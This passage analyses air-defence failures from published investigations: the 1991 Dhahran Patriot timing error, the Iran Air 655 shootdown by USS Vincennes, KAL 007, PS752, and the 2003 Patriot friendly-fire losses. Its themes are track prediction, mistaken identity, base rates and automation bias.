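A short coasting limit and a narrow gate guard against phantom targets, but both make it easier to lose a real one. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Patriot battery responsible for the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that 97 people were wounded and that nobody fired a Patriot as the missile came down.

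GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to a timing error. Patriot's radar first searched a whole beam. If it detected something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of detection to predict where it would appear next, and placed a range gate there. It then processed only returns from inside the gate, and needed one to confirm the Scud and track it.

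The computer kept time as a whole number of tenths of a second since it was last switched on. To make a prediction it had to convert that count into a number with a fractional part, and its registers were only 24 bits long. The conversion cut the value slightly short, as Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, recounts. The loss was about one part in a million, and it grew for as long as the system stayed on. (The times used in the prediction cannot all have carried the same error, or it would have cancelled out.)

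After eight hours the timing error was 0.0275 seconds and the gate was 55 m off. After about 20 hours the gate was 137 m off, and the target fell outside it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, so the error was 0.3433 seconds and the gate was 687 m off, five times the distance at which tracking failed. These distances imply a target flying at about 2,000 m/s, which is faster than the 3,750 mph that GAO gives for a Scud. At the lower speed the gate would have been about 575 m off, and the target would still have been outside it.

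Two weeks earlier, on 11 February, the Army had received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot stopped tracking at a shift of 50%, and the shift grew in proportion to time, so Army officials could have calculated a limit of 20 hours. They did not. They assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours at a time, since Patriot was designed to move every few hours. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Crews could reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, but they did not know that they needed to. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, and it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

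Checking the track's age would not have caught this fault, because the radar's first detection of the Scud was fresh. The gate was in the wrong place, so the chance of detecting the Scud inside it was close to zero, and the missing return was no evidence that the Scud was absent. Missed detections are useful evidence only if the sensor is known to have been searching in the right place.

### Firing at a predicted position

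Air defence needs prediction to hit fast targets. A Scud travelling at 3,750 mph covers nearly 1.7 km every second, so an interceptor that takes ten seconds to reach it must fly to a point about 17 km beyond the last radar return.

Missile defences can also fire at a target that their own radar has not found. Lockheed Martin's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense System Engages Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile* (2011) describes an April 2011 test off Hawaii in which an American warship with the Aegis system launched an interceptor using data from a remote radar, before its own radar had picked up the target. Engineers call this launch on remote. *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense System Scores Another Hit* (2013) reports a test in which the cruiser USS Lake Erie worked out its aim from a track supplied by satellites, fired about five minutes after the target's launch, and destroyed the target.

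In December 2018 a land-based Aegis site in Hawaii went a step further with "engage on remote". The interceptor locked on to its target using track data from a sensor outside the site's own system, according to CSIS's *US Successfully Intercepts IRBM Target in SM-3 IIA Test*. The Department of War says sensors on the ground, in the air and in space supplied data for the engagement through a shared command network. Arms Control Association's *Advances Made in Aegis Intercept Test* notes that a sensor placed further forward allows an earlier attempt at interception.

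These tests are good evidence that a crew can safely aim with somebody else's track. In each test a sensor was observing the target, though the firing unit's own radar was not, which makes a remote track very different from a projected one. But the tests don't show how well the system would recognise an empty track, because the testers had launched the target and everyone knew it existed.

When a computer predicts where a known target will be in ten seconds, the next return can correct the prediction. But it is a mistake in reasoning to presume that a target exists because the computer is still predicting its position, and a more accurate filter will not fix that. A simple way to catch this mistake is to ask whether the screen would look any different if the object had vanished just after its last return. If not, the moving symbol is no evidence that anything is there, even if it moves smoothly.

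A track that fails this test can still tell a commander where to point a radar or send a fighter to look.

### What a display should show

At a minimum, someone deciding whether to fire needs the time of the last return, the sensor that produced it, and a region showing how far off the position could be. The time should be that of the detection, because message times can mislead. *Asterix category 062* (2025) defines the main time stamp in the European air traffic format as the time for which the computer calculated the position, so a projected track can carry the present time.

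The format has better fields for this. One flag marks a track as coasting when its last update is older than a limit set by each system. Other flags do the same for individual types of sensor. Another shows that a computer created or updated the track from a flight plan because no surveillance data were available, as was the case with United 93's symbol after the crash.

Even these fields can mislead. The age of the last radar detection has a maximum value of 63.75 seconds, which means "63.75 seconds or more", so the field shows the same value for a gap of two minutes as for one of 25. A field named "Measured Position" can contain an extrapolated position if a sensor's own tracker had no detection. Both conventions are tolerable in air traffic control, where a track a minute old is already useless for keeping aircraft separated. Someone considering an attack needs the clock time of the last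 detection, however long ago it was.

The error region should grow while the track coasts, and the display should give the number of missed sweeps beside it, because a region alone suggests that the object must be somewhere inside. The display should also show when the sensor could not have seen the object, or an operator may count those sweeps as misses. But more symbols give the operator more to read in a hurry. Experiments described later test whether showing uncertainty improves the decisions of people supervising weapons.

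Much of this fits into a spoken report. For United 93 it would have been "last radar return 10:03, Cleveland Center, 125 miles out, nothing since", which takes only slightly longer to say than "60 miles out, confirmed as hijack".

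## Checking that the track belongs to the right object

An accurate, up-to-date track can still lead people to attack the wrong aircraft if it carries another aircraft's identification. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's radar was tracking the airliner continuously and accurately, but an operator had attached another aircraft's radio reply to the track, and the crew took the airliner for a fighter.

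### How identities get mixed up

When two aircraft fly close together, the computer has two predictions and two returns, and it has to decide which return belongs to which track. Suppose the predictions are a distance D apart, the returns are a distance d apart along the same line, and σ² is the combined variance of prediction and radar (P′ + R in the earlier notation). If both pairings are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the uncrossed one, where each return goes to the track on its own side, are:

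odds = e^(D × d / σ²)

Suppose a second aircraft is 500 m to one side of the track in the earlier table, the radar error is 100 m, and the returns are also 500 m apart. Ten seconds after the last return, σ² is about 23,000 m² and the odds for the likelier pairing are better than 50,000 to 1. After a minute without returns, σ² is 182,000 m² and the odds are only 4 to 1, so a computer that picks the likelier pairing will be wrong about one time in five. If the predictions coincide, D is zero and position can't show which pairing is right. If two pilots approach each other and then turn away, the computer can continue both tracks straight ahead and attach each to the other aircraft.

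After a swap, both tracks look normal because each still receives a new return on every sweep, but each carries the other aircraft's number and label.

One object can also end up with two track numbers. Ships that share tracks over a data link may each detect the same aircraft and number it separately, and their computers must then match the two tracks. If the north alignment of two radars differs by one degree, they place an aircraft 100 km away at points 1.7 km apart, and the software may show two aircraft. When the computers merge the tracks, they drop one number, which may later be reused for another object. Anyone who still remembers the old number can then call up the wrong object.

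IFF replies need association too. The receiving set works out where a reply came from by its direction and delay. Some sets let an operator listen only for replies from a chosen area, and whatever answers from that area appears on the readout, whether or not it is the aircraft the operator has in mind. (IFF equipment can also malfunction, as it did on the cruiser USS Gettysburg, a case told later.)

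A radar that is wrong about north creates a different problem, because it rotates everything on the screen. An object at distance r appears at the right distance and height but in the wrong direction. For an alignment error of φ, the displayed position is off by:

2 × r × sin(φ / 2)

After its forces shot down an airliner in 2020, Iran said the air defence unit's radar had been misaligned by 107 degrees. An error of that size shifts an aircraft's plotted position by 1.6 times its distance from the radar.

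### Iran Air 655

The fullest account of the Vincennes case is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team had the ship's data tapes and could compare what the computers recorded with what the crew remembered. Times here are in Coordinated Universal Time, which the military calls Zulu.

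Vincennes had Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced air defence system. The ship began exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz at 0643. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and American commanders had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The crew therefore had some reason to expect a fighter from that direction.

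Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 0647, 27 minutes late. Vincennes' radar detected it almost immediately, 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Its transponder was sending code 6760 in Mode III, which civil aircraft use and military aircraft can also use. The ship's main system recorded that code throughout the flight and never recorded a military one.

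The identification supervisor, who handled IFF, also had a separate readout. When he selected a track, the readout picked up replies from the area around the aircraft's position at that moment, but that area did not move with the aircraft. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew six to eight nautical miles towards the ship in that time, while the readout still covered the airfield. At about 0650 it showed a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100, which American crews associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty's team concluded that the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far along the surface of the sea.

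The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit, and another operator put the tag "F-14" on the large display in front of the captain, Will Rogers. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer at another console, then queried the aircraft again, which was the right test, and got only a Mode III reply. The military (Mode II) reply did not reappear, but nobody removed the tag. Several crew members remembered hearing "F-14" or "F-4" as early as take-off. If their memories were right, the earlier Mode II reply confirmed what they already believed.

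They might have seen their mistake from the flight schedule, but the supervisor, who checked it when the track first appeared, did not find the flight. In his history *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), director of the US Navy's history office, attributes this to the darkness of the control room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

At 0651, with the aircraft 28 nautical miles away, the officer advising Rogers on air defence told the task force commander in Bahrain that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. The commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Less had no usable data link, so he could not check the track. At about the same time, an officer behind Rogers jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show he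 had heard.

One of the ship's two main guns had jammed a minute earlier, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and equipment to the floor. Rogers was mostly watching the gunboats. When the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, he held his fire because nobody had detected a fighter's radar emissions from it.

Rogers then heard that the aircraft was diving. Once it was about 15 nautical miles away, the tactical information coordinator reported its range and altitude in every gap on the voice circuit, and by the end he was shouting. The air defence officer passed on the reports of a dive without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown a climb. He told the investigators, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people." Rogers ordered the ship to fire at about 0654, less than four minutes after he first learned of the aircraft. Two missiles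 hit the airliner eight nautical miles away as it climbed through about 13,500 feet, inside its airway and just below its assigned altitude of 14,000 feet.

The altitudes that operators later remembered differ from those on the tapes:

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude an operator remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
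| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 10 nautical miles (missile launch) | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |

The first and last memories belong to the same operator, who remembered a descent of 4,200 feet where the tapes show a climb of more than 4,500. He said he had not been able to get the figure of 7,800 feet out of his mind. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Fogarty's team used this to explain another operator's memory of the same figure. Some of the crew had apparently seen a real reading after the attack and remembered it as coming before, so their memories are poor evidence of what they saw when Rogers decided. This mistake doesn't explain the reports of a dive, though, because several people heard those before the missiles were launched.

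### Warnings that did not identify the aircraft

The crew also treated the pilot's failure to answer warnings as evidence against him. Cox counts seven warnings on a military distress frequency and three on the international civil one. Fogarty's team thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and with two air traffic control units.

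Even if the pilot heard the warnings, he had to work out that they were meant for him. Most addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by course, speed and altitude, and some addressed an "Iranian F-14". According to a 1993 article from the US Naval Institute, the Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, that only one message was unmistakably for his aircraft. The frigate USS Sides sent it about 40 seconds before the launch. The message quoted his transponder code, 6760, which a pilot can read off his own controls. Fogarty's team recommended including the code in all such warnings.

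### What Sides knew

Sides was about 18 nautical miles from Vincennes and had its own radar contact with the airliner. Two of its operators read the 6700-series code and concluded that the aircraft was a "HAJ flight", their term for this regular Iranian service. One said they had reported this to the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it.

The captain, David Carlson, judged separately that the aircraft was no threat. It was climbing and fairly slow, it was not emitting radar signals, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship in this way. He had aimed his missile-control radar at it, which usually made Iranian military pilots turn back, but it flew on. Its continued flight was weak evidence of hostility, because airliners do not normally carry receivers that detect such a radar.

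Carlson told the US Naval Institute that he had still thought the aircraft was an F-14, though not a dangerous one. He did not learn that his operators had recognised an airliner's code until minutes after the aircraft had fallen into the sea. Cox, however, writes that Carlson had recognised a civilian airliner. By Carlson's account, when he heard Rogers announce that he would shoot, he questioned his own judgement instead of challenging the decision, because Vincennes had Aegis and an intelligence team. "He must know something I don't know," he thought. He later said that he should have pressed for another look.

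The crew of Sides assessed the danger more accurately and identified the aircraft correctly, but neither the assessment nor the identification reached Rogers. The ships' data link carried the track without trouble. It also brought Sides the F-14 label, which Carlson gave extra weight because it came from a better-equipped ship.

### The reused number and the misread screen

There are two competing explanations for why Rogers heard that a climbing aircraft was diving. One is that somebody looked up the wrong track. Vincennes had first numbered the airliner 4474, while Sides had numbered it 4131. Vincennes' computer adopted Sides' number when the airliner was more than 30 nautical miles away. This freed 4474, which was reassigned to a US Navy jet. According to Cox, Rogers then asked what 4474 was doing and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the jet, which was on its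 way down to an aircraft carrier in the Gulf of Oman.

The ship's tapes support part of this. At 0652 an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and got data on an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The airliner never went much above 385 knots before the missiles hit, yet two operators remembered 445 or 450, and the ship's report after the attack gave 445. These figures closely match the other aircraft's speed, which is the best evidence that the crew attributed some of its data to the airliner.

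The US Department of Defense report states that no "track crossover problem" occurred, but that finding covers only the possibility that two aircraft carried the number 4131 at once, not the possibility that someone asked for 4474 from memory.

The US Naval Institute's article objects that Rogers had announced his intention to shoot before 4474 reappeared. He had, but he then let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point without firing, so a false report after that could still have changed his mind.

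The timing and altitudes fit this explanation less well. The jet was at 11,900 feet when the operator looked, not 7,800, and its number disappeared from the system 40 seconds later. The tactical information coordinator remembered 11,000 feet at 15 nautical miles, which was correct for the airliner, and reported a descent only after that. He gave ranges of 11, 10 and 9 nautical miles with his reports of the descent, which could not have come from a jet 110 nautical miles away. The published timeline, which has many deletions, also does not show Rogers asking about 4474.

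The other explanation is that the combat system worked well and a crew under stress misread it. Navy medical officers whom Fogarty consulted called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they already expect. The coordinator had no doubt that he was watching an F-14 heading for the ship, and a fighter about to attack would be expected to descend. He may have mixed up the range and altitude columns on his readout, or he may have called out only ranges, which were falling, and listeners may have taken them for altitudes. Three other operators supported the report of a dive, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. The medical officers arrived after the hearings had closed, so they offered a plausible reading of the testimony but did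 not test it.

Misreading explains the reports of a dive better than the jet's data does, although that data may account for the wrong speed. The display already showed the tag "F-14" at 0650, before anyone called up the reused number, and the tag gave the crew a reason to believe the reports that followed.

Aegis functioned as designed, but the design made both mistakes easier. The IFF listening area did not follow the selected aircraft, and the large displays could not show altitude or whether it was rising or falling. An operator had to read a number on a small screen, remember it, and compare it with the next one while the guns were firing. Fogarty's team recommended looking at ways to change both features.

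The reviewers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also pointed out that a missing Mode II reply proves little, because Iranian fighters had flown against American ships in April without answering in any mode. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the last report of a dive might have been pivotal. Fogarty's team wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

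Crist and Fogarty's team have the better argument. Rogers had already shown at 20 nautical miles that he would wait when the evidence was incomplete, and the team considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. The correct altitude was available on consoles all over the control room. (The investigation judged that Rogers had acted prudently on what he was told, a verdict discussed later.)

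Just before firing, a crew could check the track by reading out its number, current altitude and previous altitude together. For Iran Air 655 that would have been "4131, now 12,400 feet, was 11,200", which takes a few seconds to say and would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, not diving. The check works only if the reader takes the numbers from the screen, not from the last voice report.

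### KAL 007, 1983

Five years earlier, Soviet controllers had made a different error of association when they mistook a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 for an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft that had been flying off the Kamchatka peninsula. The airliner, on its way from Anchorage to Seoul, had strayed far off course and crossed the peninsula. A Soviet fighter shot it down near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board.

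ICAO reopened its investigation after Russia handed over the flight recorders and records of Soviet military communications. It concluded in its 1993 report that Soviet air defence staff had assumed the aircraft was an RC-135 and had not made every effort to identify it, although some doubts about its identity remained. The controllers had assigned another aircraft's identity to the radar track of a real aircraft.

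The fighter pilot could see the 747's lights flashing, and he reported that it did not answer his IFF query. A Western airliner could not have answered a Soviet military query, so the lack of a reply was no evidence either way. The identity assigned to the aircraft over Kamchatka was kept as it flew to Sakhalin, even after a fighter came close to it.

### PS752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (PS752) a few minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq used by American troops, and its air defence forces expected a counterattack. The unit had a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries both radar and short-range missiles.

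The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) traces the start of the disaster to a misalignment. After moving the vehicle, the crew failed to reset its north alignment correctly, so every direction on the screen was wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was approaching from the southeast, on a bearing of 143 degrees, but the operator saw it at 250 degrees, roughly where an attack from Iraq would come from. At a distance of 12 km, the error would have shifted the airliner's apparent position by about 19 km.

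The operator detected the aircraft at 02:43:56 Zulu and sent its details to a coordination centre 25 seconds later. According to the Iranian report, the message did not get through. He had received no reply when he fired at 02:44:41, although his orders forbade firing without approval. He fired again 30 seconds later. About 20 minutes before his message, the same air defence organisation had cleared the flight to start its engines. Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* says the centre might therefore have recognised the alignment error if the message had arrived.

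The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts only part of this account. Its investigators, who also had access to classified intelligence, thought a misalignment was likely and found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval. They could not confirm that he had tried to contact the centre. They did not accept that the misalignment explained the attack, because it would have changed the aircraft's apparent direction but not its speed or climb. Iran never explained how the operator mistook a climbing airliner for a cruise missile.

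The Canadian investigators also questioned how the misalignment arose. Iran's final report said the 105-degree error arose when the unit moved 100 metres at 01:24 Zulu, but such a short move would not normally require the crew to realign the system. Iran also said that the unit then stayed on standby until five minutes before PS752 took off, which the investigators found hard to believe of a unit on the highest alert. With the radar off during standby, the crew would have had no chance to notice the error on earlier flights.

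If the radar was on, the unit had plenty of chances to notice that it was misaligned. Nine flights had left the same airport that night before PS752, four of them after the unit's reported move. A misaligned radar would have shown those four coming from the southwest too. The airport's controllers knew where the flights were, so comparing one flight's actual position with its displayed position would have revealed an error of more than 100 degrees. The Canadian investigators concluded that the unit's commanders very likely missed several of these chances, and that Iran's account wrongly blamed the operator alone.

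## Checking what the computer says the object is

Iran left its operator's mistake unexplained, but American and British investigators explained more about two similar ones. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 because their screens showed the aircraft as missiles. Three airmen died. The crews had no orders to attack aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board, their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

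### How a track gets its label

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where two soldiers sit. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes how the computer works out each object's height, speed and trajectory. It uses these to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, distinguish between types of missile and predict where a missile will land. The soldiers see the result as an icon.

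Ballistic missiles ought to be easy to recognise. Once the engine burns out, gravity and air resistance determine the path, so the computer can project it back to a launch point and forward to an impact point. An anti-radiation missile flies more like an aircraft. Its signs are high speed, descent and a course towards the radar, but a jet returning to an airfield near the battery shows the same signs. Seen from the radar, both stay on an almost constant bearing as they approach.

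Designers have to decide how wide a range of speeds, heights and angles the computer will treat as a missile's. Widening the range may help it recognise an unfamiliar weapon, but also makes it misidentify more aircraft as missiles. Patriot's range for anti-radiation missiles was very wide because programmers had based it on the many types available around the world. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, suggests that they did this because Patriot units serve in so many countries.

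The lack of an IFF reply also counts towards the missile label, even though a friendly jet with a faulty set gives none either.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, RAF Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second aircraft in a pair. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which had the flight recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The pilot had just begun his descent and was a little below 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft, killing him and his navigator instantly.

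The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. The track now met every criterion for a missile, and they fired. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed.

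Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives a much shorter decision time, less than ten seconds. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human errors behind both losses. But he mentions the figure only in passing, so the board's estimate deserves more weight.

Nobody outside the battery approved the shot. The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence, and they had little chance to consult anyone. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery to reach battalion headquarters. They had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. The Tornado was keeping to the published speeds and heights for returning to base, which procedural identification relies on, but the battery crew could not recognise this. The people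 who wrote those procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

The board ruled out the claim, made in some published accounts, that the dead airmen had left their IFF switched off. Early word at another battery had also blamed the airmen. Ground crew had tested the encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. The board still found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure of a kind that set off no warning in the cockpit. The airmen could not follow the procedure for returning without IFF because they did not know they needed to.

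Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the codes at the battery. McCarthy points out that this left the crew dependent on one means of identification, which failed. The board considered the missing codes a contributory factor. But if a power failure had disabled the whole IFF set, the Tornado would not have responded in Mode 1 either.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board's longer list of causes is more convincing. The missing transponder reply could lead the computer to classify the Tornado as a missile only because the other criteria were loose enough for a landing jet to meet them.

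### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders responded by having Patriot units put their launchers on standby. In automatic mode the computer fires unless someone stops it, but with the launchers on standby it could not fire until someone made them ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look at each target (*Patriot Wars*, 2017).

On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed. A Patriot battery told its headquarters, the Information Coordination Center, that one of the jets was an Iraqi missile, and the centre designated the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later the crew of a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was coming at them.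 Each report made the people at all three sites more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Riggs (2004), a Texas television journalist who had travelled with the battalion before the shooting, gives more detail in his report *Blue On Blue*. His unnamed sources said that the second battery's screen showed a missile launched from inside Iraq, tracked by several batteries and predicted to hit the second battery itself. The crew had only seconds before the predicted impact. They could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

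Hawley's account of the order differs from Central Command's. In his account, the tactical director at headquarters said "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know what mode they were in or forgot under pressure. Riggs's sources also describe an order to bring the launchers up, not an order to fire. If they and Hawley are right, nobody made a separate decision to shoot, and the standby rule, which was meant to ensure one, failed the first time it was needed.

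The sources also disagree about what was on the screen. In Central Command's account, operators mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference produced a false track where there was no object. The interceptors were PAC-3s, a new type that switches on its own radar seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found White's F/A-18 instead of a missile.

This matters because the speed check would have caught a mislabelled F/A-18, which flies much more slowly than a ballistic missile, but not a false track that moved like a missile. At another battery, about 100 miles to the south, the second F/A-18 also turned into a missile symbol, according to Riggs. That crew had longer to study the flight data and held their fire despite orders to launch. This suggests that the check could work, at least for some of these tracks. Investigators may never settle what happened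 in White's case, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

### Postol's ghost targets

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has hypothesised how interference could create a missile track. His slides, titled *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, consider two similar radars, in the same operating mode, that both illuminate one aircraft. The first radar receives the echo of its own pulse and, slightly later, an echo of the second radar's pulse. If the first radar's computer treats the later echo as one of its own, it places a second object further away in the same direction.

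Radio waves cover 30 km in 0.1 milliseconds, and a radar halves the path because it assumes a round trip, so a delay of 0.1 milliseconds puts the "ghost" 15 km beyond the aircraft. The radar beam points upwards, so the ghost also appears higher than the aircraft. For an aircraft 20 km away at a height of 10 km, the ghost would be 35 km away at a height of 17.5 km. The ghost moves as the aircraft moves, but at a different speed and rate of descent. Postol calculates that for some heights and radar spacings, the ghost of an ordinary jet would descend like one of Iraq's short-range ballistic missiles.

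The Arms Control Association reports that an American study of the war mentioned interference between electronic signals as a possible contributor to the loss of the F/A-18, which fits the ghost explanation. But each ghost would appear along its own radar's line of sight, so two batteries some distance apart would show ghosts in different places, and a computer would have had to join them into one missile. The Tornado's loss can be explained without a ghost, since its real flight path met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

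If overlapping radars did cause the false track, the batteries' agreement was poor evidence that a missile existed, because one cause could have misled them both.

### How a rare error became 18% of engagements

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting. Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. Measured against flights, the error was very rare:

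2 / 41,000 = 0.005%, or one flight in 20,500

Measured against engagements by US crews, it was common:

2 / (9 + 2) = 18%

These percentages have different denominators. The 0.005% is a pilot's risk per flight, which is low for a war. The 18% is more relevant to a crew about to fire, who need to know how likely it is that the target is friendly. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 11 engagements, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

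The gap between the percentages comes from the number of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. With about 60 batteries operating, it estimated that crews had millions of opportunities to see a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could lead a crew to fire on one. The table applies the 2003 error rate to two hypothetical cases, assuming that crews engage every missile.

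| Case | Friendly flights | Enemy missiles | Friendly aircraft engaged | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| The same war with one missile | 41,000 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| One day of mass attack | 1,400 | 100 | 0.07 on average | 0.07% |

Depending on which of the three cases it faced, an equally competent crew could be wrong two times in three or less than once in a thousand. In a real mass attack, the error rate per flight would probably rise because crews would have less time and a more crowded screen. To get the wrong share below 1% in the conditions of 2003, crews would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights, roughly 1/22 of the actual rate.

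By the same reasoning, a missing IFF reply proves little. Suppose, for illustration, that one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to reply. If the odds start at 4,000 to 1 in favour of a friendly aircraft, a missing reply reduces them to 200 to 1. The flight path would then have to be 200 times as typical of missiles as of friendly aircraft to make the odds even. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises.

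For the Tornado, the starting odds were better still. A Central Command list in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* includes ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile fired by Iraq, but no anti-radiation missile. Aircraft usually launch such missiles, and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that Iraq flew no aircraft during the war. A crew in the first days of an invasion could not be sure that this would last, but the British board was right that the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

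The 18% also leaves out the false missile symbols that crews saw and rejected. Riggs reported hundreds of them, many from before the invasion. If 100 appeared during the fighting, and the real missiles were the nine that crews engaged and the six they left alone because of where they were going to land, 87% of missile symbols would have been false. This figure is rough because several batteries may have displayed the same missile. On the day after White's death, one battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Sources told Riggs that the symbols were probably friendly aircraft.

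### Why crews believed the label

Hawley (2007) traces the losses to decisions made years earlier. Patriot's computer had mislabelled tracks in a series of operational tests. Engineers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and warnings about it did not get into training or operating procedures. Soldiers still believed that the system would not misidentify an aircraft as a missile. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War strengthened that belief, despite the failure at Dhahran, and crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

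Training made this worse because it emphasised drills that crews could carry out by rote, and exercises rarely required them to doubt what they saw. The Army also put inexperienced people in important positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with such limited training. Hawley calls the result automation bias. Later sections discuss how well experiments support this explanation.

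Hawley was not a neutral judge, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but the Defense Science Board reached much the same view. It found that IFF was unreliable, that air defence units could not properly share and match their tracks, and that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq. It wrote that a battery could be "very much alone". The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were unlikely to be flying.

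Blind trust in the computer explains the Tornado shootdown better than it explains the F/A-18 shootdown. Riggs had watched soldiers in White's area struggle with false missile tracks for weeks before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, burst into their operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said they had almost fired at a Navy F-18. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative, and the company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. The soldiers knew a missile symbol might be wrong but had no reliable way to tell which ones were. White's jet, or whatever the radar was following, produced a more convincing symbol than the earlier false tracks, and other batteries seemed to confirm it.

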